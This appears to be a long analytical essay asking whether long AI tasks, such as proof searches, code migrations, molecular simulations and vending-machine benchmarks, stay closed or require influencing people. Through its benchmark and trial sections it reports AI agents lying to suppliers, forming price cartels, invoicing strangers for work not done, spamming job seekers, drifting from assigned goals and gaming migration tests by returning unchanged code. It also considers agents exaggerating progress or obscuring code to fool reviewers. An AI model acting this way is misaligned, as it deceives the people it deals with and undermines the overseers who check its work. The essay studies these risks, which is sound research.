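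This is good evidence that a search can reach a major result without people redirecting it. Such a search might depend on none of the staff's decisions, or only on the decision to let the model keep running. This doesn't show that the search could do without earlier research. The paper has 92 references, although we can't tell from the list which works Claude used during the search and which it added while writing.

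The specification gap, between the formal theorem and the printed claim, remained. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper as stating that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Suppose a reviewer misses a mismatch 10% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both miss it 1% of the time, but two copies of the same model that share every blind spot would still miss it 10% of the time. Novaknown also reports that OpenAI, which announced its own refutation the same day, had formally proved a weaker theorem than the one it announced. In both cases, the kernel's check of the formal theorem stands, but it is unclear how much of the printed claim that theorem covers.

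### Credit and the future of mathematics

The Navier–Stokes proof mostly affects mathematics, because it has little direct bearing on engineering. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a blowup would be interesting but would not radically change how people model the weather, because they already know from experience what their simulations can do. He was more worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances in mathematics.

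A dispute over credit began immediately. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used models from several companies, including OpenAI, for their work, and they announced their results about 12 hours before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from them, and whether their private material in Codex had played a part. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship for working at Anthropic. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, and recognizes their priority on the forced Euler problem. It says anonymized data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

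The argument over who deserves credit is purely a downstream effect of the search. The kernel's result would be the same whoever won it, so the agents had nothing to gain from the argument. The question of where the ideas came from is partly about the search itself, and The Next Web points out that a Lean proof can't settle it. If the pair's drafts did reach the model through training, they were one more stored input, like the published papers. That would matter a great deal to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but it wouldn't have given the agents a reason to influence either of them during the run.

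The proof also made people ask what mathematicians will do now. Buckmaster compared the moment to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede quote that comparison in *After Math* (2026) and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. If it is, many mathematicians may have to change their plans, but the agents' success didn't depend on what they decide.

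### What would reveal a hidden dependence

The sorting of inputs above relies mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could test the sorting by repeating the search with an input removed.

Removing the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa from the cached internet wouldn't be enough to test whether the search depends on the literature, because the model may have learned their method in training. A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before 2021, when Martínez-Zoroa introduced the method in a doctoral dissertation. If that model failed, the search probably needed their ideas. Either way, the search's footprint would stay the same, because the papers are fixed.

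Removing human steering is more important. OpenAI could fix the prompts, the model and the number of agents for each problem before the search starts, then not intervene until the deadline. If steered searches succeeded and unsteered ones didn't, success depended partly on the staff's decisions during the run.

Even light steering can matter. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other agents and found a new lower bound, a lesser result than the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Sumner contributed hardly anything except encouragement such as "keep going". But without the second prompt, the work might have ended after the 650 failed ideas. A program that sent the same message every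 few hours might have done just as well, without involving a person whom the agents could try to persuade.

One failed repeat would be weak evidence, because a search involves luck. If a steered search succeeds half the time, an equally good unsteered search would also fail half the time. Five failures in a row would be more convincing, since an equally good search would have only about a 3% chance of that, but at $6.5 million each they would cost over $32 million. Starting with the Euler problem, which used 100 agents, would be much cheaper. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, called the Navier–Stokes run very expensive but said such costs tend to fall.

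OpenAI could also replace its staff's judgment with a rule written in advance, such as a program that moves agents to a problem whenever Lean verifies a closely related result. The agents could then get more computers only by proving results. If this worked as well as the staff did, the program could direct the agents from inside the workspace.

The easiest test is for OpenAI to compare the progress the groups reported with what later turned out to be correct, which requires no new search. If groups exaggerated more when the staff were deciding where to send agents, then the agents were already trying to influence the people they depended on.

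## Whether a fixed test suite can capture a large code migration

A proof search needs a formal statement, and people sometimes write the wrong one. Code migration seems to avoid this problem. In a migration, programmers move software to a new programming language, framework, operating environment or build system without changing what it does. They might rewrite a C library in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, or move a bank's programs from COBOL to Java. Nobody has to write down what the new program should do, because the old one still runs. A programmer who isn't sure how the new program should treat a negative account balance can give one to the old program and see what it does.

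A code migration looks like a closed task, even when it would take a team months, because a checker can run the same inputs through the old and new programs and compare the results. No customer has to do anything for the new program to pass.

### Why an untouched program gets full marks

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, define a successful migration by two conditions. The migration condition is that the new technology builds the finished program and the old technology is gone from both the code and the build. The preservation condition is that behavior stays the same:

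O(new program) = O(old program)

Here O is everything an outsider can observe about the finished program, such as its output, its replies to web requests and the files it installs.

A suite of behavioral tests can check only whether a migration preserves the old program's behavior. If the tests are observations of the old program and the score is the share of them that a submission reproduces, an agent that hands back the old code unchanged scores 100%, however many tests there are. Bug fixes don't have this problem, since at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it.

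An agent that returns the old code gets full marks within the rules, without tampering with the checker. The fault is a specification gap, because the people who set the task wanted a migration and the tests only measure whether anything broke.

Closing this gap requires inspecting the code itself. Some of this can be automated. For example, a Rust "migration" that still calls the old C code would fail to build on a machine with no C compiler. Other cases take judgment. Five attempts to move cmark, a C library for the Markdown text format, into Rust passed every behavioral test, but the new code copied the C statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, so it lacked the safety that was the reason for the migration.

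### Twenty migrations and 520 runs

Hong and colleagues chose 20 open-source projects, including the SQLite database and the zlib compression library, with about 867,000 lines of code in total. The agent must change the language in seven tasks, the framework in seven, the platform in three and the build system in three. It gets the original code, the tools for both the old and new technologies, and 6 to 30 hours, with no network access beyond its connection to the model. Hong and colleagues tested eight models, four of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 26 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 20 tasks once, for 520 runs.

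Each submission faced up to three stages of checking. In the first, an AI judge read both versions of the code and decided whether the migration had happened. Two software researchers independently judged 156 of the runs and agreed with it on 140. The AI judge was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. The second stage was a fixed suite of 130,118 checks, which Hong and colleagues made by running the original programs and recording the results. A submission had to pass every check for its task. In the third stage, six AI agents had an hour each to find a difference that the suite had missed. An agent could reject a submission only by supplying a working test that the original passed and the new version repeatedly failed.

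| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Did not migrate, and failed some fixed checks | 150 |
| Did not migrate, but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Migrated, but failed some fixed checks | 252 |
| Migrated and passed every fixed check, but an agent then found a difference | 60 |
| Passed everything | 28 |

The fixed suite alone would have accepted 118 runs, about four times as many as passed every check. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 47 out of 100, and for 13 of the tasks no model produced an accepted solution. These results are from August 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

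Many of the failed runs came close to passing. Of the 340 runs that did migrate, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them. With about 6,500 checks per task, a run that passes 99% can still fail about 65. Eighteen runs failed exactly one check, and the same few checks tended to recur. In one website migration, four different models passed all but one of the 21,769 checks. The original home page's address ended in "/#/", but in their versions it ended in "/", which would break bookmarks and shared links.

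The later tests found stranger differences. A Go library for reading data files accepts a comma in place of the decimal point in a time, so it reads "21:59:43,10" as a fraction of a second past 21:59:43. The version migrated to Zig treated it as ordinary text. After a particular sequence of operations, the migrated SQLite left behind a temporary file that the original deletes. The people who wrote the fixed suite hadn't thought of either case, but the original programs handled both correctly.

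Language rewrites had the longest time budgets, 12 to 30 hours, and the lowest average score, 5.6 out of 100. Build-system changes had 6 hours and averaged 31.4. The two kinds of work differ in much more than length, so this doesn't show that length caused the lower scores. The agents on the longer tasks worked in the same sort of sealed environment as the others, and the extra hours didn't require contact with anyone outside it.

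### Rebuilding programs without their source code

*MirrorCode* extends the running time much further. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developed this benchmark with METR. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and see some example tests. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, biology tools, and interpreters, which are programs that run other programs.

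An agent can't score by doing nothing, because it starts without any code to submit. It could still wrap the original program in a thin layer of new code, so Epoch AI scores the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. The agent could also memorize the answers to the example tests, so on average 34% of the tests are hidden. The new program's text output and error messages must exactly match the original's, and an attempt counts as a solution only if it passes every test. When Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by cheating, none succeeded.

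In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and that test was for a rarely used command. Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. It probably did not fully solve the program, because according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, no model had solved any of the large programs when the benchmark launched in June 2026. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

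At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Epoch AI's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so its scores aren't comparable with the launch scores.

The 19-day run took more than 30 times as long as the gotree run and cost about ten times as much. It had no internet access and was still judged against a program in its own workspace. As with the larger proof search, running longer mainly required more spending on computing.

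It is less clear how many dependent steps these tasks take. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that most of the programs are collections of standard functions that a model can write one at a time. If so, rebuilding one is closer to many short tasks than to one long task, by the reasoning METR applies to a thousand separate mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the agent also has to design a structure for the whole program, which it can't copy piece by piece because it never sees the original code. Both can be true of the same benchmark because its programs differ. A toolkit with 40 separate commands splits up more easily than an interpreter, where a poor decision about how to store variables can spoil all the later work. The programs are also open source, so models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI doesn't think memory explains most of the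 results, since models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to know.

### Stronger checkers

The old program gives the right answer only for inputs that somebody tries. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes how American Express researchers looked for those inputs. They translated COBOL programs into Java and ran both versions on ordinary computers with simulated databases and message queues. They used six search methods to look for inputs that would send the programs down new branches, the different paths code can take at a decision point.

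After a while the searches stopped finding new branches. Some code, for example, might run only after an error that the simulated database never produces. An AI agent then made matching changes to both programs so that the search could reach the blocked code. The researchers' system kept a change only if it reached new branches and the two programs still gave matching results. On an internal program similar to those American Express uses in production, the tests reached 91.9% of branch outcomes, leaving 8.1% untested, and the Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test. Tests that rely on these changes give slightly weaker evidence than ordinary tests, because neither altered program is the one that would go into service.

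Agents can also leave out a whole component without failing any test, if no test uses it. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a system meant to catch such omissions. The system divides a migration into milestones, and at each one the new code has to pass the tests for that milestone and all earlier ones. The tests come from an outside suite that the agents are told never to edit. The agent that runs them is told not to write code for the new program, and an ordinary program controls when to move on, so an agent can't end the work by saying it has finished.

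Habibi and colleagues used an AI system called CodeMeepo to move a 15,554-line program from Python to Rust. The program manages the optical modules in network switches. CodeMeepo's version passed all 105 tests on a simulated switch, compared with 53 for the best rival system using the same model. Another AI agent then compared the old and new code part by part and found four behaviors of the old program that no test covered. CodeMeepo added each of them to its plan as new work.

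A proof can cover every input, but so far it covers only part of a migration. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, first had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, which is also a programming language. The agents then looked for faster versions of individual functions. For each one they had to prove

f(x) = f′(x) for every input x

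where f is the existing function and f′ the faster one. They produced 92 proved rewrites, which sped up 47 of 51 uses of the applications that the researchers measured. Nobody had to write a specification, because f already was one.

However, these proofs only compare one piece of Lean code with another. The researchers checked the step from the original language into Lean by running both versions on many inputs, so a mistake in that step could go undetected, and the proofs would then preserve it. The proofs also don't cover anything Lean doesn't define, such as reading a file or calling outside code. A program that uses a database does much of its work through such operations.

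### When the checker grows after the work is done

In the last stage of SWE Refactor Bench, agents write the tests after reading the submission, so the checker isn't fixed. The other methods differ in what they hold constant.

| Work | What stays the same | What can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | The original program and the recorded checks | Tests written after submission |
| Ferenczi and colleagues | The rule that both programs must agree | Test inputs and simulated surroundings |
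| Habibi and colleagues | The outside test suite | The list of parts still to migrate |
| Ye and colleagues | The function to match and the equation to prove | Nothing |

The six agents can't change what counts as success, as a client could by rewriting the acceptance tests, because the original program has to pass every test they submit. If O(new program) = O(old program), no valid test can separate the two. The new tests check whether the submission met a standard that existed before the work began, and the agent that did the migration gains nothing by persuading anyone to want something different.

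A migrating agent could gain by making differences harder to find. The verdict depends a good deal on which agents review the code. Two of the six reviewers ran on Claude Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half of the 88 submissions, while the other four each found one in about a quarter. Without the two strong reviewers, 46 submissions would have passed instead of 28. So an agent whose code got past those two but not the weaker ones would raise its chance of acceptance at this stage from about 32% to 52%. It might do that with needlessly confusing code or misleading comments. Hong and colleagues don't report any such behavior, and the migrating agents had no contact with the reviewers, but the reviewers are still part of the causal footprint. So is the AI judge in the first stage, which is probably easier to influence because it gives an opinion instead of a test that runs.

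This footprint doesn't grow with the length of the migration. A 30-hour task has the same judge and the same six reviewers as a 6-hour one. But a bigger program gives the reviewers more to search in the same hour, so more differences may get through.

People also revise checkers between rounds of work. In May 2026, Meta released ProgramBench, another benchmark in which agents rebuild programs they can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks of the same kind, with better controls against duplicate tests and cheating. Such revisions make old and new scores hard to compare, but each run stays closed, because an agent partway through a task can't affect the tests people will write for future agents.

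### From the last test to the first customer

The American Express work shows where the closed part of a company's migration is likely to end. According to Ferenczi and colleagues, a company first reproduces the old system exactly, then often runs the old and new systems under strict evaluation until it trusts the new one enough to switch traffic to it. It starts to improve the design only after that. They took all their measurements before release, in simulated surroundings.

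Programs that agree in testing can still differ later because of how the data was moved. IBM mainframes usually store text in an encoding that sorts letters before digits, while most other computers sort digits first. Suppose a monthly report lists accounts by codes such as "A17" and "4B2". If the testers moved the COBOL program to ordinary hardware and it took on that hardware's sorting order, its report would match the new version's even though both differed from the mainframe's. A company can still test for this by copying its real data and comparing the new system with the mainframe itself. That test is also part of the closed work, although it needs access to systems that other teams control.

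Real transactions are a better test than invented ones, but it takes many of them to include rare cases. If an odd case comes up once in a million transactions, 100,000 transactions have only about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance takes about three million. Some cases occur only on certain dates. A company that starts running the old and new systems together in March 2027 won't test a leap day until 2028, unless it replays old records.

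Replaying past records through the new system requires no new information from the outside world, because the old system's answers are already on file. But those records reflect how customers behaved with the old system. If the new one takes three seconds longer to confirm a payment, some people will press the button again, and the company will get duplicate payments that aren't in last year's records. Comparing outputs can't reveal this in advance, because it depends on how people respond to the delay.

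The closed part therefore ends before the switch, when someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Even if the old and new programs agree on ten million transactions, a manager can refuse to move real customers, perhaps because the last migration went badly. From then on, success depends on that manager, the staff who can switch back to the old system, and the customers. An agent responsible for the whole migration could gain by persuading them. It might also do something helpful, such as writing to everyone who had shared a link that was about to break.

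The old program can't show what people want, either. Ferenczi and colleagues mention "broken-as-usual" cases, where a system departs from its original design in a way that has become part of the product. Suppose a program has rounded interest the wrong way for twenty years and other departments have adjusted their calculations to match. A faithful migration keeps the error. If the company decides to correct it, the old program is no longer the reference for that calculation, and someone has to negotiate a new rule with the departments that depend on it.

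Faster coding doesn't speed up these decisions by the same amount. According to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, the payments company Stripe found in early testing that Claude Fable 5 could carry out a migration across 50 million lines of Ruby code in a day that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A company in that position might still want to watch a full month of payments before it trusts the new code.

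The number of people a release affects also has little to do with how long the code took to write. Stripe controls its own codebase and can change most of the code that depends on a given part. The zlib library is far smaller, but so many other programs use it that nobody could ask all their owners which quirks they rely on. A short migration of zlib could affect far more outsiders after release than a long migration inside one company.

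### The closing of decomp.dev

In matching decompilation, hobbyists write source code that compiles into exactly the same machine code as an original video game, which is an even stricter test than matching a program's output. They do it to find glitches, make modifications or run old games on new machines. Comparing the machine code takes a moment, but decompiling a moderately large game used to take several volunteers years.

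The website decomp.dev, which began in 2024, tracked these projects and showed progress bars to keep contributors motivated, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. On 15 October 2026 its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that it was closing. In Koebler's (2026) *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Encounter says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work much faster when people guided them and reviewed the code. But others were taking unfinished volunteer projects, completing them with AI and contributing little or nothing back, and the site could no longer track which projects were led mainly by people. Encounter wrote that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". The site has disabled its public index but will keep records of existing projects, according to Radar Digital's *AI game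 ports divide preservation communities*.

The closure is a downstream effect. The volunteers' reactions don't affect whether an agent matches a game's machine code, so it had no reason to drive them away or to keep them. Koebler connects the closure with other AI-made copies, including mostly working versions of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, which worry people who sell software. Their customers' decisions don't affect whether a copy passes its tests either.

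The volunteers' reaction could still affect later projects, because the people who finished games with AI often started from code that volunteers had published. If volunteers now keep their partial work private, the next agent will start with less in its workspace, and anyone who wants that work will have to ask them for it.

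## Whether long simulations stay separate from the world they model

A programmer migrating a bank's software can settle any question by running the old program, but someone simulating a protein or a shop can't check against the real one in the same way, because it is outside the computer.

In scientific computing, the job is to run the simulation, and a longer job computes more time steps. AI researchers also build simulated worlds in which an agent does the work, such as running a shop, and a longer task gives the agent more simulated days to manage.

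### Four hundred billion steps

Molecular dynamics calculates how the atoms in a molecule move. The program works out the force on each atom from the positions of the others, moves every atom a tiny distance, and repeats. A common rule for the move is

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t)·Δt + ½·a(t)·Δt²

Here x is an atom's position, v its velocity, a its acceleration, and Δt the time step. The step has to be short enough to follow the atoms' fastest vibrations, so it is usually a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second).

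In 2010 scientists at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, reported a simulation that followed a small protein in water for about a millisecond. At 2.5 femtoseconds per step, the simulation needed about 400 billion steps. Their purpose-built computer, Anton, could simulate roughly 10 to 20 microseconds a day for a system of that size, so the run took roughly 50 to 100 days.

Each step of a molecular dynamics simulation depends on the one before, so nobody can shorten the job by doing the steps in parallel. But every step, including the last, needs only the atoms' positions and velocities and a rule for the forces. Climate simulations are similar. A simulated century takes about 1.75 million half-hour steps, and researchers choose the future greenhouse gas emissions before the run starts, so nothing governments do during the run affects it.

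A simulation can therefore run through an enormous number of dependent steps without affecting more of the world, apart from the people who keep the computer running. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because the program makes no decisions and never has to work around a surprise, which is the part of long work that Soares thinks leads to wanting.

### What the checks can't catch

One fixed check uses conservation laws. The total energy of an isolated group of atoms should stay the same, so if it creeps upward over a run, the time steps are too long or rounding errors are adding up. Climate modelers similarly check that their programs don't create or destroy water.

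Another check is convergence, which means that the answer settles down as the steps get shorter. With the rule above, the error in an average quantity shrinks roughly with the square of the time step:

result(Δt) ≈ R + c·Δt²

If steps of 2 femtoseconds give 10.4 and steps of 1 femtosecond give 10.1, then c is 0.1 and R, the answer for infinitely short steps, is 10.0. Researchers have to compare averages because the paths of single atoms don't converge. A tiny difference at the start soon puts an atom on a different path.

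R is the exact answer to the equations, but the equations may be wrong. In 2008 a group at the University of Illinois simulated a protein fragment for 10 microseconds, about long enough for it to fold. The real fragment folds into a sheet, but the simulated one formed helices. The group later traced the failure to the rule it used to calculate forces, which gave the wrong shapes a lower energy than the right one. A simulation with a wrong force rule can still conserve energy and converge, and more steps would only have given the fragment longer to settle into a wrong shape. The group knew something was wrong because others had measured the real fragment.

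This is a specification gap, and an agent could benefit from it without cheating. An agent designing proteins to score well under that force rule would earn points for helices that don't form in a test tube. Correcting the rule takes new measurements and scientists who agree on how to interpret them, so improving a simulation is a more open task than running one.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

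Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built a simulated world to see whether agents can stay coherent over long periods. In the original version, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. In one of the runs that went badly wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly concluded that its orders had arrived and couldn't stock the machine. After about 18 simulated days, it declared the business closed. When the daily fees continued, it sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

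The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

A simulated year is much shorter than a real year in both running time and task length. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, which would take about 7 to 12 days at 100 tokens a second. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run, the job would take 100 to 200 hours, or roughly a working month.

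Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gave the following average balances. The descriptions of conduct also draw on the Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct toward simulated parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
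| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price.

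Collusion also varies between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better but was less successful. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model, though it still joined some cartels and earned less than earlier models. Honesty does not necessarily lower earnings, since GPT-6 Astra later earned the most without lying.

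### Goals that drift over a long run

An agent might also lose track of its goal over a long run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, AIES 2025) tested agents that managed a simulated investment fund in quarterly steps. The agent's instructions gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks served that goal, and the others served a competing one, such as profit.

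The researchers first ran each agent without any pressure and recorded φ_b, the share of its budget that it invested in line with its goal. They then measured the same share under test conditions, φ_e. The drift score is

drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if that is negative

An agent has a drift score of 0.2 if it invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60% in the test. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and averaged each score over 20 runs.

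In one test, simulated emails and news articles nudged agents away from their assigned goal and toward a competing one for 30 quarters. When the instructions simply stated the assigned goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Telling agents to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

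In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profit for 2 to 64 quarters as a step toward cutting emissions, then switch back. Most models drifted more after longer profit phases, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs. But after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, and with emails urging it to continue, it failed to sell many of the high-emission stocks it already held.

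To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with one repeated token, keeping the record the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead cleared the record but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase. The agents seem to have been copying their own past behavior. Similarly, the models in the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues made more errors when their record contained errors.

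The emails in this simulation came from a collection written in advance, so the agent had nobody to persuade, however long it ran. A long run can therefore change an agent's behavior even when it gives the agent nobody new to influence. Simulated time is a poor guide to how much work an agent has done, since the sixty-four quarters cover 16 simulated years but took only about 90,000 tokens, far fewer than one year with the vending machine.

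### A small footprint outside and a growing one inside

The fixed checker in Vending-Bench is the agent's final bank balance, and an agent can score well without any real person doing anything. It is therefore a closed task, however long a period it simulates.

Inside the simulation, the task looks as open as running a real shop, because the agent can gain by influencing suppliers and customers. These simulated parties make up the task's simulated footprint. If an agent buys from one supplier at a time, and each month there is a 5% chance that the supplier goes out of business and has to be replaced, the agent will use an average of 1 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.6 suppliers in a year and 7 in ten years, with no change in the task's real footprint.

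The simulated footprint can also grow without more time, for example if the agent runs ten machines instead of one. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, examines how agents perform at different scales as well as over time, which could help researchers separate the effects of scale and time.

Simulated shops give some support to the view that longer tasks require steering more of the world, since more simulated time brings in more parties worth steering, such as suppliers. But this happens because the designers modeled a business. Running a protein simulation for more steps adds no such parties.

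### Whether simulated conduct predicts real conduct

A small real footprint is less reassuring if agents practice dishonesty in simulations and carry the habit into open tasks.

There is a simple argument that a model's behavior in a simulation would carry over to real use. A language model's output depends on its input, plus some randomness. If the simulated emails were exactly like real ones, the model would lie equally often in both settings, because it couldn't tell them apart. In its written guidance for Claude, Anthropic generally accepts that the model may exploit a mistake in a training environment, but warns that such environments can be hard to distinguish from real use. Andon Labs also based the simulation's difficult suppliers and late deliveries on its experience with its own vending machines.

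In practice, the inputs do differ. An agent whose instructions say that only the final balance counts may treat the task as a game like poker, where bluffing is allowed. Simulated suppliers can't sue a dishonest customer or warn each other about one. TechFeed reports that the agents in the Arena knew their rivals were AIs, though human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. A cartel of programs may seem harmless. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the result doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business.

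A trial with real money adds to the worry. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and none of the models earned anything. So agents do deceive real people for money, at least when their only instruction is to make it. These agents also reached hundreds of strangers in three days, while a year in the vending simulation needs no real people.

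### What happened in real shops

Other real trials went wrong in a different way. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop to see how the simulated research would carry over to the physical world. Andon Labs concluded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that the agents running its real vending machines regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff often stepped in. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked one agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

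The agents in the simulation exploited other parties, while in these shops customers exploited the agents. This might be because the 2025 shops used older models, or because simulated buyers don't try to trick an agent for fun, as some real customers do.

Later trials have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a promising first two weeks at a café in Stockholm, though some customers may have come because an AI ran it. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the AI manager of a San Francisco shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The manager had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarizes a reporter's visit to an AI-run San Francisco shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

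In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. In December 2026, it listed 15 businesses with 12 sales between them. All 15 were losing money, for a total loss of $2,742. Simulated profits have so far been a poor guide to real ones. These results don't settle whether simulated lying predicts real lying, because an agent can be bad at business and still be dishonest.

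### The same agent in both settings

None of these trials compared a simulated shop with an equivalent real one. A proper comparison would use the same model version, instructions, tools, starting money and rule for counting lies in both settings.

If an agent lies in 10% of its emails to simulated suppliers and 5% of its emails to real ones, researchers would need about 435 emails of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because an agent may repeat a lie, so emails from the same run aren't independent. The time required is a bigger problem. Simulating a year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in computing, but a real-world run would take a full year, and by then the model would be out of date. Comparing the first two or three months would be more practical, and it could still show whether lying becomes more common as a run goes on.

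The real and simulated shops would also have to be doing about equally well financially. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small AI-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. It found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the agent's options for recovering them are often harmful. If the real shop were losing money and the simulated one were thriving, the agent might behave worse in the real shop for that reason alone.

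If the two rates differed, researchers could change one part of the simulation at a time to find out why. They might recruit real wholesalers who agree to receive some dishonest emails, and give the agent their replies instead of simulated ones. If the agent lied less when real people answered, the simulated suppliers would be part of the reason for the gap. If it lied just as often, researchers could next change the instruction that only the bank balance counts.

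## What kind of task the measured growth in length covers

Most claims that AI systems can do longer and longer tasks rest on one graph, METR's plot of AI models' time horizons against their release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it, often to argue that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

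If METR's longer tasks depended on more people and institutions than its shorter ones, the graph would be evidence that AI systems can steer more of the world. But if nearly all the tasks are closed, the graph shows only that AI systems can do more work inside a workspace.

### From human times to a horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate crosses 50%, where length is based on how long people take on the same tasks. These people are mostly contractors in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The AI system attempts each task six times. METR then uses both software and people to look for runs in which it cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change those scores.

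METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives the steepness of the curve, β, as roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, on average for the original tasks, so each doubling divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A system with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would succeed on about 35% of 16-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks, and would reach 80% only on tasks of about 1.6 hours. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to what people can safely delegate, and METR points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

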